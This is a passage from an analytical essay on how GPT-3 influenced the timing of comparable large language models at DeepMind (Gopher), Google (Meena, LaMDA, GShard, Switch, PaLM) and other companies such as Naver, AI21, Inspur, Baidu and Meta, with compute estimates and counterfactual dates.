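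The most likely explanation is that the group changed what it counts. These programs learned largely by playing against themselves, which takes far more computation than adjusting the network afterwards. AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess, ran its network about 800 times to choose each move, or 160,000 times in a 200-move game. Its main training run used about 41 years of TPU time, spread over 5,000 chips, but the table lists only 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If that were the total, each chip would have been working at about a thousandth of its capacity, so the figure can't include the games.

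How early GPT-3 looks depends on whether the trend includes game-playing programs. If AlphaGo Zero used 10²³ FLOP in October 2017 and training compute grew fivefold a year, the formula gives a model with GPT-3's compute by about June 2018, two years before OpenAI published one. By that measure, GPT-3 was early for a language model but late for AI as a whole. In its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI excluded the two AlphaGo programs as outliers because most of their compute went into simulated games. Even without them, it found that the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind only around mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared.

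The AlphaGo programs are weak evidence about language models. Most of the chips used to play AlphaZero's games were first-generation TPUs, which could run a network but not train one, so DeepMind could not have switched them to training a large language model. AlphaStar and Meena are better evidence because both used third-generation TPUs, which could train such a model.

By the start of 2020, Alphabet had the hardware to train GPT-3. The 1,024 TPUs that Google used to train Meena, running at the same speed, would have taken about 85 days. Google also already had software for dividing a large network among many chips. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, at cloud prices from December 2023. A dollar bought less computation in 2020, but the cost would still have been small compared with Alphabet's research budget.

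Google had just used 10²³ FLOP to train a chatbot, Meena, so Alphabet was not simply unwilling to devote compute to language. But neither Google nor DeepMind had used that much to train a very large network to predict text in general, without a particular product or task in mind. This fits Rethink Priorities' view that the two laboratories had yet to see the value of such models. However, AlphaStar and Meena show only that Alphabet had the chips. Other teams wanted them too, and using 1,024 TPUs for three months would have displaced their research.

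## DeepMind and Gopher

About half a year after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind used 4,096 of Alphabet's TPUs to train a large language model called Gopher. It has 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Of the laboratories that built comparable models, DeepMind was the closest behind OpenAI, but it kept Gopher private for a year, so the gap looked wider to outsiders than it was.

### When DeepMind finished the model

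*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that training Gopher took 920 hours in November and December 2020. An uninterrupted run would have lasted 38 days and ended no earlier than 9 December. In November the team also collected the web pages that made up about half of the training text, so training must have begun almost as soon as the text was ready.

DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.6 times GPT-3's training compute. Rae and colleagues report 6.3 × 10²³ because they include calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. DeepMind announced the model on 8 December 2021 in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021).

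| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| End of GPT-3's training (October 2019, Cottier's guess) | End of Gopher's training (December 2020) | 14 |
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | End of Gopher's training (December 2020) | 6 to 7 |
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | Gopher paper (December 2021) | 18 |

The observed lag is therefore about 14 months, and it is only as reliable as Cottier's guess about when OpenAI finished GPT-3.

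These dates don't show whether DeepMind started before or after it read the GPT-3 paper. Five months passed between that paper and the earliest possible start of Gopher's training. Cottier estimates that Meta later took only 78 days from starting a project to having a trained copy of GPT-3, though Meta had better published software. A well-staffed laboratory could perhaps have done all the preparation for Gopher in the summer and autumn of 2020.

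### How it compared with GPT-3

Gopher was clearly the stronger model on tests of reading and knowledge. All the scores below come from few-shot prompting.

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 46.8% | 71.6% |
| RACE-m (middle-school reading exams) | 58.1% | 75.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.9% | 60.0% |

Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks for which Rae and colleagues had a comparison. It improved much less in mathematics, logic and common sense. Size doesn't explain all of its lead, since Microsoft and NVIDIA's larger model, with 530 billion parameters, scored only 47.9% on RACE-h. But good text seems to have helped only in combination with size. DeepMind trained a model with 7.1 billion parameters on the same text as Gopher, and it scored 30.6%, when random guessing would get about 25%.

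The MMLU result also shows how little outsiders knew about DeepMind's progress. In September 2021, 73 forecasters competing for prizes predicted that the best score on the test would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Nine months before those forecasts, DeepMind already had a model that could score 60.0%. Cottier's estimate that experts would have expected GPT-3 in April 2021 has the same weakness, because experts outside a laboratory can't take its unpublished models into account.

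### What DeepMind took from OpenAI

Rae and colleagues based Gopher on the design in OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 paper and made only two changes to the basic design. They used a simpler method of keeping the numbers that pass between layers within a steady range. They also represented the distance between tokens instead of each token's position in the passage, which lets the model handle longer passages than those it was trained on.

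DeepMind probably also took the figure of 300 billion training tokens from OpenAI. It had assembled 2.35 trillion tokens and used less than 13% of them, so it wasn't short of text. The simplest explanation is that the team wanted to match GPT-3.

The sizes of DeepMind's models also suggest that GPT-3 influenced the project. The largest of the six models DeepMind reported is 39 times the size of the second largest. A laboratory that didn't know whether a model with more than 100 billion parameters would be any good would probably have tried one with 30 or 50 billion first. DeepMind may have trained such a model and left it out of the paper, but after GPT-3 it had less need to train one.

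To fit Gopher into memory, the team used the methods behind Microsoft's ZeRO and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, so it benefited indirectly from GPT-2 here too. But Google's own software could probably have done the same thing.

DeepMind did much of the remaining work itself. It wrote its own training software and connected four "pods" of 1,024 chips each, which handled different layers of the network and passed their results along. It also made a mistake that GPT-3's example couldn't prevent. To save memory, the team stored each parameter in only 16 bits. Late in training, many adjustments to a parameter are smaller than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so ordinary rounding would erase them. The team rounded up or down at random so that small adjustments would still count on average. Later tests on a model with 417 million parameters showed that this still made the results worse. Rae and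 colleagues advise others to keep a more precise copy of the parameters.

Jack Rae, the paper's first author, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Scaling "Thinking"* (2025) that training a model with 100 billion parameters or more was at "an alchemy stage" at the time, with a huge number of things that could go wrong. That suggests a limit to how much time OpenAI's example could have saved. The GPT-3 paper showed DeepMind that a very large model was worth having, but DeepMind still had to learn how to train one. Rae placed the work "let's say 6 years ago", which would be 2019, but that estimate is too rough to show that the work began before the GPT-3 paper.

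### Irving's move from OpenAI

The best evidence for an early start comes from Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had already begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push". It wasn't clear whether he meant that the push came from early knowledge of GPT-3 inside the field, the paper, the publicity that followed or some mixture.

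Irving wanted large language models for safety research. One of his proposals, called debate, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a person judges which is right. The hope is that a person can spot the better argument even when the question is too hard to answer alone. In episode 16 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety, Irving said that he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had first studied such schemes at OpenAI through thought experiments and toy mathematical models. People talk problems through in language, so testing the schemes properly required systems that could do the same. Irving said he "carried that forward at DeepMind" by scaling up models and then tuning them for this purpose.

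This motive didn't depend on GPT-3. A researcher who wants two machines to hold a useful argument has a reason to want better language models, whether or not a competitor has just built one. Unusually, the motive also didn't require a product or a record score, so DeepMind's safety researchers could have kept a modest scaling project going for some time with little support from the rest of the laboratory.

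But the person who brought this motive to DeepMind came from OpenAI. Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in the same month that Irving changed jobs, so DeepMind's project began before GPT-3 was made public but probably after it was trained. Irving also knew the thinking behind GPT-3. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he remembered debating with Amodei at OpenAI's blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if you trained a model on examples of good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving doubted this, but he had heard the case for scale from the man who went on to lead the work on GPT-3. That experience could have mattered at DeepMind even if he passed on no secrets.

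Irving has some reason to remember an early start, since it gives him a larger role, but the Gopher paper supports him. It lists him among the six people who designed the model and its training and among the project's research advisers, and it gives his email address for questions about the model. His remark about GPT-3's "push" also reduces his share of the credit, which makes it more believable.

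He didn't tell Cottier how large these early models were, or when DeepMind decided to build one with 280 billion parameters. In late 2019, "scaleup" could easily have meant a model with a few billion parameters. Rae and colleagues don't give the date of the decision either.

### Hassabis changes his mind

Using four pods for more than a month would have needed support from DeepMind's leaders, and Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, had doubted language models for years. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind, told UX Magazine that Hassabis had regarded the first GPT and GPT-2 as more or less a dead end. Hassabis changed his mind in 2020, when GPT-3's answers no longer looked like regurgitated text.

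The doubts went back to DeepMind's founding in 2010. According to an excerpt from the book published in UX Magazine, the founding business plan rejected the influential idea that "language is intelligence expressed" as "mistaken". Hassabis thought that words were symbols, and that a machine could learn what they meant only by acting in the world or in a simulation of it. He argued that someone who had read all of Wikipedia still wouldn't know how it feels to pick up a glass.

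He also thought that human behaviour was too varied for any collection of text to capture. He told Mallaby that a few years earlier he might have put the number of possibilities at around 10⁵⁰. He now thinks it is closer to 10¹³, because the internet contains roughly 14 trillion words, which seem to cover most of what people do.

Hassabis gave these explanations after ChatGPT had come out, and they can't be quite what persuaded him in 2020. He said, for example, that language models learn about the physical world partly from the people hired to test them. OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 without any such feedback, on an amount of text equal to only about 2% of the 14 trillion words. He probably found its answers impressive first and worked out the reasons later. His claim to have changed his mind is easier to believe, because in making it he admits that a competitor saw something he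 had missed.

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written by a former DeepMind employee after ChatGPT's release, gives a similar picture of the laboratory. In this account, DeepMind clearly had the skill and the resources, but it chose problems with a definite endpoint, such as beating the best Go players or predicting the shapes of proteins, and it valued papers in leading scientific journals. Nobody knew how good GPT-3 had to be to count as a success, and academic reviewers tended to dismiss such work as mere engineering. The former employee thinks a laboratory with those values was very unlikely to put serious money into GPT-3.

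GPT-3 made it much easier for later developers to justify the expense of training a large language model. Once OpenAI had published its scores, DeepMind had something to beat, and the Gopher paper consists largely of comparisons with earlier language models. Without GPT-3, somebody at DeepMind would have had to argue for the expense without being able to say what scores would count as success.

Even after finishing Gopher, DeepMind was less committed to language models than OpenAI was. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, noted that DeepMind had done far less work on language than its main rivals had. Oriol Vinyals, one of the model's developers, told Kahn that "we don't think that language or scale is the only way to go". Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head of research, said the company had no plans to turn Gopher into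 a product.

Irving's account and Mallaby's fit together if a small group was already scaling up language models in early 2020 and the leadership gave that group far more chips because of GPT-3. An "organizational push" is a good description of a chief executive changing his mind. Rae told The Cognitive Revolution about a similar sequence at Google. In September and October 2024, Google set up teams to work on "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI had released its first such model that September. Google's teams had promising results within about a month and released a model in December. Rae attributed this speed partly to Google's earlier work on the same techniques. Rae thinks laboratories react faster now than they used to, so six months from the GPT-3 paper to a finished Gopher looks quick for 2020, and even quicker if the preparation began only that summer.

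### When would Gopher have come without GPT-3?

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. By that estimate, DeepMind would have had Gopher in June 2021 without GPT-3, with a range from January 2021 to June 2022. Cottier relied partly on what Irving told him and made the estimate years before Mallaby's book came out. Hassabis's account is a reason to move the dates later.

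The case for an early date is that DeepMind didn't need anything as large as Gopher to reach the threshold for a GPT-3-scale model. With 300 billion tokens, a dense model crosses 10²³ FLOP at about 56 billion parameters:

10²³ / (6 × 300 billion) ≈ 56 billion

Such a model takes a fifth of Gopher's compute. At the speed of Gopher's run, one pod of 1,024 chips would have finished it in about 30 days, and Google had already spent that much pod time on its chatbot Meena. It would also have been easier to build, since Rae and colleagues found they didn't need the technique for linking pods when a single pod was enough. A safety team with one influential supporter might have got permission to train it even while Hassabis remained doubtful. On this view, GPT-3 mainly led DeepMind to build a bigger model, and without GPT-3 a smaller one would have been ready by about March 2021.

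The case for a late date rests on how unimpressive the smaller models were. DeepMind's 7.1-billion-parameter model did barely better than guessing on its reading tests. Gopher was the first model to do significantly better than chance on multiple-choice questions in another test, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. A sceptic who wanted signs of understanding before paying for a larger model would have found few.

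There was a more encouraging measure, but it required faith in prediction for its own sake. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, it fell as DeepMind's models grew:

| Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 417 million | 19.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 14.3 |
| 7.1 billion | 10.8 |
| 280 billion | 8.05 |

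OpenAI had bet on this kind of steady improvement. Irving and Rae might well have made the same argument from their own results, but their chief executive thought that text alone could never be enough. DeepMind also had other uses for its chips. If its leaders had waited for another company to provide the proof, or until the experiment was cheap enough not to need their approval, Gopher might not have arrived until the end of 2022.

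Without GPT-3, reasonable early and late dates for a model of its scale from DeepMind are therefore March 2021 and December 2022. These dates would mean that GPT-3's example sped DeepMind up by between three months and two years. Late 2021 seems most likely, because the project already had people and a purpose but probably lacked support from DeepMind's leadership. All three dates are judgements, and the late one is the least certain.

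These dates also assume that GPT-2 still existed. If OpenAI had never scaled up its first GPT, Irving would have arrived at DeepMind with his plans for debate but would not have seen how much a larger language model could do. The team would have needed another starting design, and Hassabis would have had one less reason to reconsider. That could add several months to each date and push the late one into 2023.

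## Google from Meena to LaMDA and PaLM

In December 2019, a year before DeepMind finished Gopher, Google's research division trained the chatbot Meena with about a third of GPT-3's compute. It didn't announce LaMDA, its first dense model of GPT-3's scale, until May 2021. In between, it built models that had far more parameters than GPT-3 but took much less compute to train. Any guess about what Google would have done without OpenAI depends on whether those models delayed its progress toward GPT-3's capabilities or were another way to reach them.

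### From a chatbot to a general model

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested whether a larger network and more training text, without hand-built components, were enough to make a chatbot converse well. They trained Meena, which had only 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. People judged whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 72% on the two measures, or 79% with extra filtering. Humans averaged 86%, and the best rival chatbots 56%.

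The researchers also trained many versions of Meena and found that the judges gave higher scores to those with lower perplexity, meaning better predictions of the next token. The researchers thought a chatbot might match people if its predictions improved enough, though they didn't know whether the trend would continue. So Google had its own argument for scale four months before the GPT-3 paper came out.

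A larger chatbot would need more text, however. Google trained Meena on 61 billion tokens of conversation, which the network went through 164 times. The team was surprised that a network of this size could memorize the conversations instead of getting better at new ones.

Google trained LaMDA on web pages as well as conversations. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that they collected 1.56 trillion words, 39 times as many as for Meena. They trained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters to predict the next token, and note that these could serve as general language models before being fine-tuned for conversation. LaMDA can therefore be compared with GPT-3 as a general language model, which Meena was not.

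| Model | Made public | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion, with repeats | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | 137 billion | about 430 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA's token count is calculated from its compute, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. PaLM's compute is calculated with the same rule. PaLM, also a dense model, used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so Google had more than caught up by April 2022.

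LaMDA had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena but took only about three times as much compute to train. Google trained both on 1,024 TPUs of the same type, Meena for 30 days and LaMDA for just under 58. It used the chips more efficiently for LaMDA, but the main change was training a large network on varied text with the same amount of hardware.

It isn't clear when Google finished LaMDA. In the May 2021 announcement, whose Thai version is titled *AI รุ่นใหม่ที่ใส่ใจมากขึ้น* (2021), Google described plans to try the model in its search engine, voice assistant and office software. Thoppilan and colleagues published the details in January 2022 without giving a training date. Google may have trained the largest version before the announcement or some months after it. If that version wasn't finished long before the announcement, Google's observed lag, measured from Cottier's date for the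 end of GPT-3's training, is between 19 and 27 months, compared with about 14 months for DeepMind.

### More parameters for less computing

Google was also working on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes one with 600 billion parameters, built to translate 100 languages into English.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a small network, called a feed-forward network, that processes every token. In every other layer, the GShard team replaced it with a large collection of such networks, the experts. For each token x, a gating network gives every expert a weight g, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

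y = g₁ × FFN₁(x) + g₂ × FFN₂(x) + … + g_E × FFN_E(x)

At most two of the weights are above zero. The computer can skip all the other terms, so it does about the same amount of work per token whether there are ten experts or two thousand.

The gating network tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others untrained. To prevent this, the team penalized uneven use during training and limited how many tokens each expert could process. If both of a token's experts are full, the token skips to the next layer.

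Google trained the 600-billion-parameter model in four days, on as many chips as it had used for Meena. For comparison, the researchers also trained a dense translation model with only 2.3 billion parameters, which took six weeks on the same number of chips and translated less well.

The Switch Transformer, which Google published in January 2021, simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert. *Eco2AI* (2022), a paper on the carbon emissions of AI, lists it at 1.6 trillion parameters. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gives the compute for GShard and the Switch Transformer, and dates GShard's training to April 2020 and the Switch Transformer's to October 2020.

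| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 600 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | 8.2 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10¹² |

Switch had nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a quarter of the compute. OpenAI used about 80 times as much compute per parameter for GPT-3 as Google did for GShard.

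The extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model do let it store more knowledge. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent both the transformer and the modern form of mixture-of-experts, estimated that a model can memorize roughly one fact per parameter (Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google*). But a mixture-of-experts model applies only a small part of its network to any one word, so a trillion of its parameters are no substitute for a trillion dense ones.

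A better comparison uses the number of parameters active for each token. GLaM, which Google announced in December 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only about 97 billion per token, so processing a token took a little over half as much computation as with GPT-3.

### Would Google have got there this way?

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT-3, and later ran Google's language-model work for about a year. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, Luan recalled waking up stressed every day during the project. Shazeer had given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters, and Google had the chips and its own transformer for predicting the next word. Luan assumed that OpenAI was duplicating Shazeer's work and that Google would finish first.

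Google passed a trillion parameters with Switch in October 2020, about a year after OpenAI trained GPT-3. Switch was as large as Luan had feared, but it didn't do what GPT-3 did. Google had based it on T5 and tested it mainly by fine-tuning it.

Mixture-of-experts may even have held Google back. Lepikhin and colleagues called scaling "a sure-fire approach for better model quality", but they designed their method to avoid the computation that dense models need. With it, a team could get a record parameter count and better translations in four days, so it had little reason to ask for the same chips for three months to train a dense model.

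Google was putting more compute into mixture-of-experts models. Switch used six times as much as GShard had six months earlier. If the training compute had then grown fivefold a year, the usual rate for frontier language models, one of these models would have matched GPT-3's compute by about August 2021. It wouldn't count as a GPT-3-scale model because it wouldn't be dense, but it could have had much the same abilities. GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model, slightly outscored GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks.

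Google might have built such a model without noticing few-shot prompting. Meena could read only 128 tokens of conversation at a time, about 85 words, which left little room for worked examples. GShard could only translate. Switch could have read longer prompts, but Google usually fine-tuned such models for each task.

LaMDA gave Google a better chance of discovering few-shot prompting by accident. In one experiment, the team began the conversation with a greeting in which the chatbot introduced itself as Mount Everest, and the chatbot then answered questions as the mountain. Even before fine-tuning, 85% of its messages stayed in character. Anyone building a chatbot would probably try openings like this eventually, and it is a fairly short step from there to opening with a few solved problems, as in few-shot prompting.

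But Thoppilan and colleagues compare the technique to GPT-3's prompts, so they may not have come up with it on their own. Their results made fine-tuning look far more useful than the greeting. When the model played Mount Everest, only 18% of its messages were helpful before fine-tuning, compared with 65% afterwards. A team that had never heard of GPT-3 could easily have treated the greeting as a minor trick. Google would probably still have discovered few-shot prompting with a model like LaMDA, but perhaps not until months after training it.

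### When GPT-3 became the standard

The GPT-3 paper can't have prompted Meena or GShard, because Google trained both before it came out. The Switch Transformer paper came later, but it mostly compared its model with T5. From 2021 on, Google's goals look different. The GLaM team compared its model with GPT-3 and tested it on tasks for which it was given few or no examples, and the PaLM team wanted to learn how few-shot performance improves with scale.

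Both periods influenced LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues say earlier successes inspired them, and they mention both GPT-3's few-shot learning and Google's finding that larger chatbots converse better. They also note that LaMDA took more compute than GPT-3. They thank Luan, who had brought experience of OpenAI's methods to Google, much as Irving had to DeepMind. But at least four of Meena's eleven authors also worked on LaMDA, and Meena's results had already given them a reason to build a bigger model.

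Google would therefore probably have built a successor to Meena whatever OpenAI did. It is less certain that the successor would have had 137 billion parameters. The next largest version of LaMDA had 8 billion, and such a jump is easier to justify when another company has already shown that a model with more than 100 billion parameters works. With only Meena's results to go on, the team might have stopped at 10 or 20 billion and spent the rest of its effort on fine-tuning. It found that making the model larger barely improved safety or factual accuracy, while fine-tuning improved both a lot.

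### What people at Google say about scale

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin thinks the company made a mistake after publishing the transformer paper in 2017. In a talk at Stanford University in December 2025, he said Google had "underinvested" and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute" (transcript, Stanford eCorner, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025). He gave OpenAI credit for pursuing the idea, but he also said that better algorithms had mattered more than scale over the past decade.

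Google's senior researchers had believed in scale for years. Jeff Dean, long one of the company's leading engineers, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that a 2012 experiment with an unusually large neural network had convinced his team that scaling would work. Shazeer told Patel in 2025 that he had considered predicting the next word "the best problem in the world" because a system that did it well enough could do almost anything. Both men may remember being more certain than they were, but Shazeer's talk about a trillion parameters supports his account.

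Google Brain, the research team that Dean helped to build, shared out its chips in a way that made it hard to act on this belief. Luan described an internal market in which every researcher had a credit to spend on computing, and anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thought that Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half its TPUs.

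Shazeer remembers the same arrangement more fondly. He compared it to a universal basic income, in which everyone got one credit and people could pool their credits. He thought it encouraged people to drop ideas that weren't working, whereas researchers who depend on a manager for chips have an incentive to insist that everything is going well.

In February 2026, Dean told Latent Space that he "would somewhat agree" with Luan. He had once written in a one-page memo that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources", with separate language and image projects at Google and more of both at DeepMind. The memo led to Gemini, the company's joint project. Hassabis also said that having two groups was becoming complicated because of the compute they needed (Fortune (2026)).

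One of the projects Dean mentioned was Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in March 2022. If the memo dates from around then or later, Google's efforts were still scattered about two years after the GPT-3 paper. So OpenAI's example didn't quickly make Google concentrate its resources, but Google built LaMDA and PaLM anyway.

The credit system can't have been an absolute barrier either. Besides training Meena, Google gave the GShard team 1,024 chips for six weeks to train a dense model that served mainly as a comparison. Those chips could have trained a small GPT-3-scale model in that time. By early 2020, a determined team could apparently get enough chips for such a model, though perhaps not for one as large as GPT-3.

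Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disputes that the company neglected the transformer after inventing it. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that Google had "immediately used" it in Search, where BERT and a later model called MUM produced some of the biggest quality improvements of that period. Google's *Our 10 biggest AI moments so far* dates BERT's use in Search to 2019.

Pichai is right that Google used transformers in its products, but that doesn't answer Brin's point about scale. If a model as small as BERT could noticeably improve a product with billions of users, the company had less reason to gamble on one 500 times larger. Brin's account probably deserves more weight here, because he is admitting to a failure at a company he co-founded, while Pichai is defending his own decisions.

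Pichai conceded that Google may have missed a signal. He thought the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was easier to see in programming than in ordinary language, and that OpenAI was lucky to see it there through GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. Dean told Patel that Google had judged its chatbots by the standards of a search engine, which should be right every time. It hadn't appreciated how useful they could be for other things, such as summarizing a text or drafting a letter to a vet.

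Shazeer came closest to saying that another company's example influenced Google. When Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the transformer, Shazeer replied that "probably we did need to see the size of the opportunity", and that what other companies are doing often shows this. His answer suggests that even with a believer like Shazeer on its staff, Google needed another company to show what the technology was worth.

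### An early and a late date

The early estimate is that Google would have had a GPT-3-scale model by May 2021 without OpenAI's bet. This assumes that the largest LaMDA was ready when Google announced it, and that OpenAI's example had saved Google no time. On this view, the Meena team, which already had access to enough chips, would have acted on its own evidence that better prediction makes a better chatbot. Once it ran short of conversations to train on, it would have turned to web text and ended up with a general language model.

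The late date is July 2023, if Google finished LaMDA only around the time of the paper, in January 2022, and OpenAI had saved Google 18 months, the top of Cottier's range. Without GPT-3, Google would have kept using small models in Search and mixture-of-experts models for research, and nobody would have persuaded enough colleagues to give up their chips for a large dense model. The wait probably wouldn't have lasted much beyond July 2023, because 10²³ FLOP was becoming a modest amount of compute, and Google used 25 times as much to train PaLM.

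Cottier's central estimate is that GPT-3 sped Google up by six months. Adding six months to the possible dates for LaMDA gives a range from November 2021 to July 2022. Removing GPT-2 as well should delay Google less than DeepMind, since Google had its own next-word transformer and its own evidence that scaling helped. Early 2022 therefore seems the most likely date for Google, a few months later than for DeepMind.

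## Other companies that built models of GPT-3's size

By the estimates above, without GPT-3, DeepMind would have had a model of that size by about late 2021 and Google by early 2022. A company outside Alphabet would have made such a model arrive sooner only if it had built one before DeepMind did. Companies outside Alphabet built at least six models of roughly GPT-3's size in the two years after the GPT-3 paper.

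| Model | Made public | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Relation to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | May 2021 | 82 billion, and a larger version with 204 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ for the smaller | A Korean variant of it |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | "Inspired by" it |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | October 2021 | 245 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ | Takes its results as the starting point |
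| Megatron-Turing NLG (NVIDIA and Microsoft) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | Continues a trend, with GPT-3 as the main example |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu) | December 2021 | 260 billion | Still in training | Enlarges Baidu's own model, citing GPT-3 |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | A deliberate copy |

The compute figures follow the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

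### How closely they followed GPT-3

OPT-175B is the clearest case of a project that would not have existed without GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out in *OPT* to "roughly match" GPT-3's performance and size, and they largely kept its settings. They wanted to give researchers a model they could examine directly, because OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service.

*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean, so a Korean company had an obvious gap to fill. Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, announced that its language model, HyperCLOVA, had 204 billion parameters, and compared this with GPT-3's 175 billion. The paper describes a version with 82 billion. Naver trained that version on 150 billion tokens for most of the tests, using just under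 10²³ FLOP, and on 300 billion tokens for its own applications.

AI21 Labs, a start-up in Tel Aviv, trained its model with GPT-3's settings for how much each step adjusts the model and how much text each step uses. It also tried to reproduce part of OpenAI's mix of training text (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021, *Jurassic-1*). The company advertised the model as "slightly larger" than GPT-3, but the difference comes from its vocabulary, which has about five times as many entries and takes up 3.6 billion parameters. The rest of the network is almost exactly as big as GPT-3's. Both models averaged 66.7% on ten tests given without worked examples.

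Lieber and colleagues chose Jurassic-1's number of layers using a theory published in 2020, so the design can't date from AI21's founding in 2017. According to MultiLingual's *AI21 Labs Launches Language Model, One of the Largest to Date*, the company had been working on the model since it was founded, but it may have been working on language more generally.

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, used about 16% less compute to train its Yuan model than OpenAI used for GPT-3. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives 4,095 petaflop-days for Yuan and 3,640 for GPT-3 (one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), but the Yuan figure counts eight operations per parameter per token, because the GPUs repeated some calculations to save memory, while the GPT-3 figure counts six. Counting six for both puts Yuan at about 3,070 petaflop-days. The same correction puts PanGu-α, another Chinese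 model, at only 5 × 10²² FLOP despite its 200 billion parameters, so it doesn't belong in the table.

Inspur also compared two designs by training a 13-billion-parameter model of each. The first, like GPT-3, processed each token using only the tokens before it. The second processed each token of the prompt using the prompt tokens on both sides. After fine-tuning, the second design scored higher on a set of Chinese tests, 72.7 to 69.1. Without fine-tuning, the first was slightly ahead, 56.9 to 55.8. Inspur chose the GPT-3 design because fine-tuning a model with 245 billion parameters would have cost too much. A company that had never heard of GPT-3 and still judged its models by fine-tuning them would probably have picked the second design.

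Baidu, the Chinese search company, comes closest to having a separate line of development. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an enlarged version of a model that Baidu had been developing through several versions. Besides continuing a text, the model learned to fill in missing phrases, put shuffled sentences back in order and use facts from a database. But the previous version had 10 billion parameters, about as many as Google's T5 had in 2019. Baidu then went straight to 260 billion, and the paper cites GPT-3 as evidence that such an increase was promising. Without GPT-3, Baidu would probably have taken smaller steps, starting two years behind Google.

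All these researchers would have mentioned GPT-3 anyway, since it was the model to compare with, so a citation alone is weak evidence of influence. Better evidence is that Naver, AI21 Labs and Meta all trained models on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had, a figure they were unlikely to reach independently. In 2022, DeepMind found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Rethink Priorities estimates that a developer using that balance could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

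### What a copy can tell us

When a company finishes a model depends on when it decides to build one and how long the work takes. A model made in imitation of GPT-3 gives a fair idea of how long the work takes, but it is very weak evidence of when the company would have decided to build one without GPT-3, because GPT-3 prompted the decision.

In an account on Futurium, a European Commission website, Naver says it began investing heavily in very large models in autumn 2020, a few months after the GPT-3 paper. It unveiled HyperCLOVA in May 2021, as Baek (2023) reports in *HyperCLOVA X learns Korean language 6,500 times more than ChatGPT*. Naver therefore needed roughly eight months after committing to the work. If it had become interested only in 2023, it might still have needed about eight months.

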